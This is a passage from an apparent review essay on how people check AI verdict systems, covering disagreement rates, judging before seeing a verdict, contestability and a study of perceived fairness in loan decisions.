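The value of a person's judgment also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In most of these experiments, half the answers or advisers were wrong, so a judge who was right 60% of the time did better than chance. But suppose a verdict system is right 95% of the time, a person judging the debate herself is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. She will disagree with the system about 32 times in 100, and the system will be right in 28 or 29 of those cases, so her disagreement should prompt a closer look rather than an automatic reversal.

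A council could combine the two tasks by having its members read the transcript and record a decision before they see the verdict. Most research already works in a similar way. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people made their decisions in several steps instead of seeing everything at once. Carro and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues also asked for an answer before the debate. In everyday use, people are more likely to see the verdict first, and we can learn little from these experiments about how well they would then check it.

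### Feeling fairly treated and catching errors

None of the participants in these experiments could change an argument and have the system recompute its answer. Rahman and colleagues' judges came closest because they could question the models, but they had no verdict to contest. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 34 explanation systems, which found that interactive explanations contributed most to people's understanding but were used least. Understanding a system better may help people contest it, but the analysis did not count corrected errors.

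The best-known experiment that varied both explanation and contestation measured perceived fairness. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people about decisions on loan applications. They varied whether the applicant received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the process and whether the applicant could contest the decision. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Both perceptions contributed to the overall impression of fairness. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had any effect.

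Perceived fairness matters in its own right, because people have to live with decisions that go against them. But it doesn't measure how many errors are caught, and neither did trust in the Dutch police experiments. If a bank added an appeal form and then rejected every appeal, its fairness ratings in a survey like this might well go up, because participants would be rating the description of the procedure rather than its results. Human oversight could also catch many wrong refusals without making the procedure seem any fairer to applicants, who would not see the corrections.
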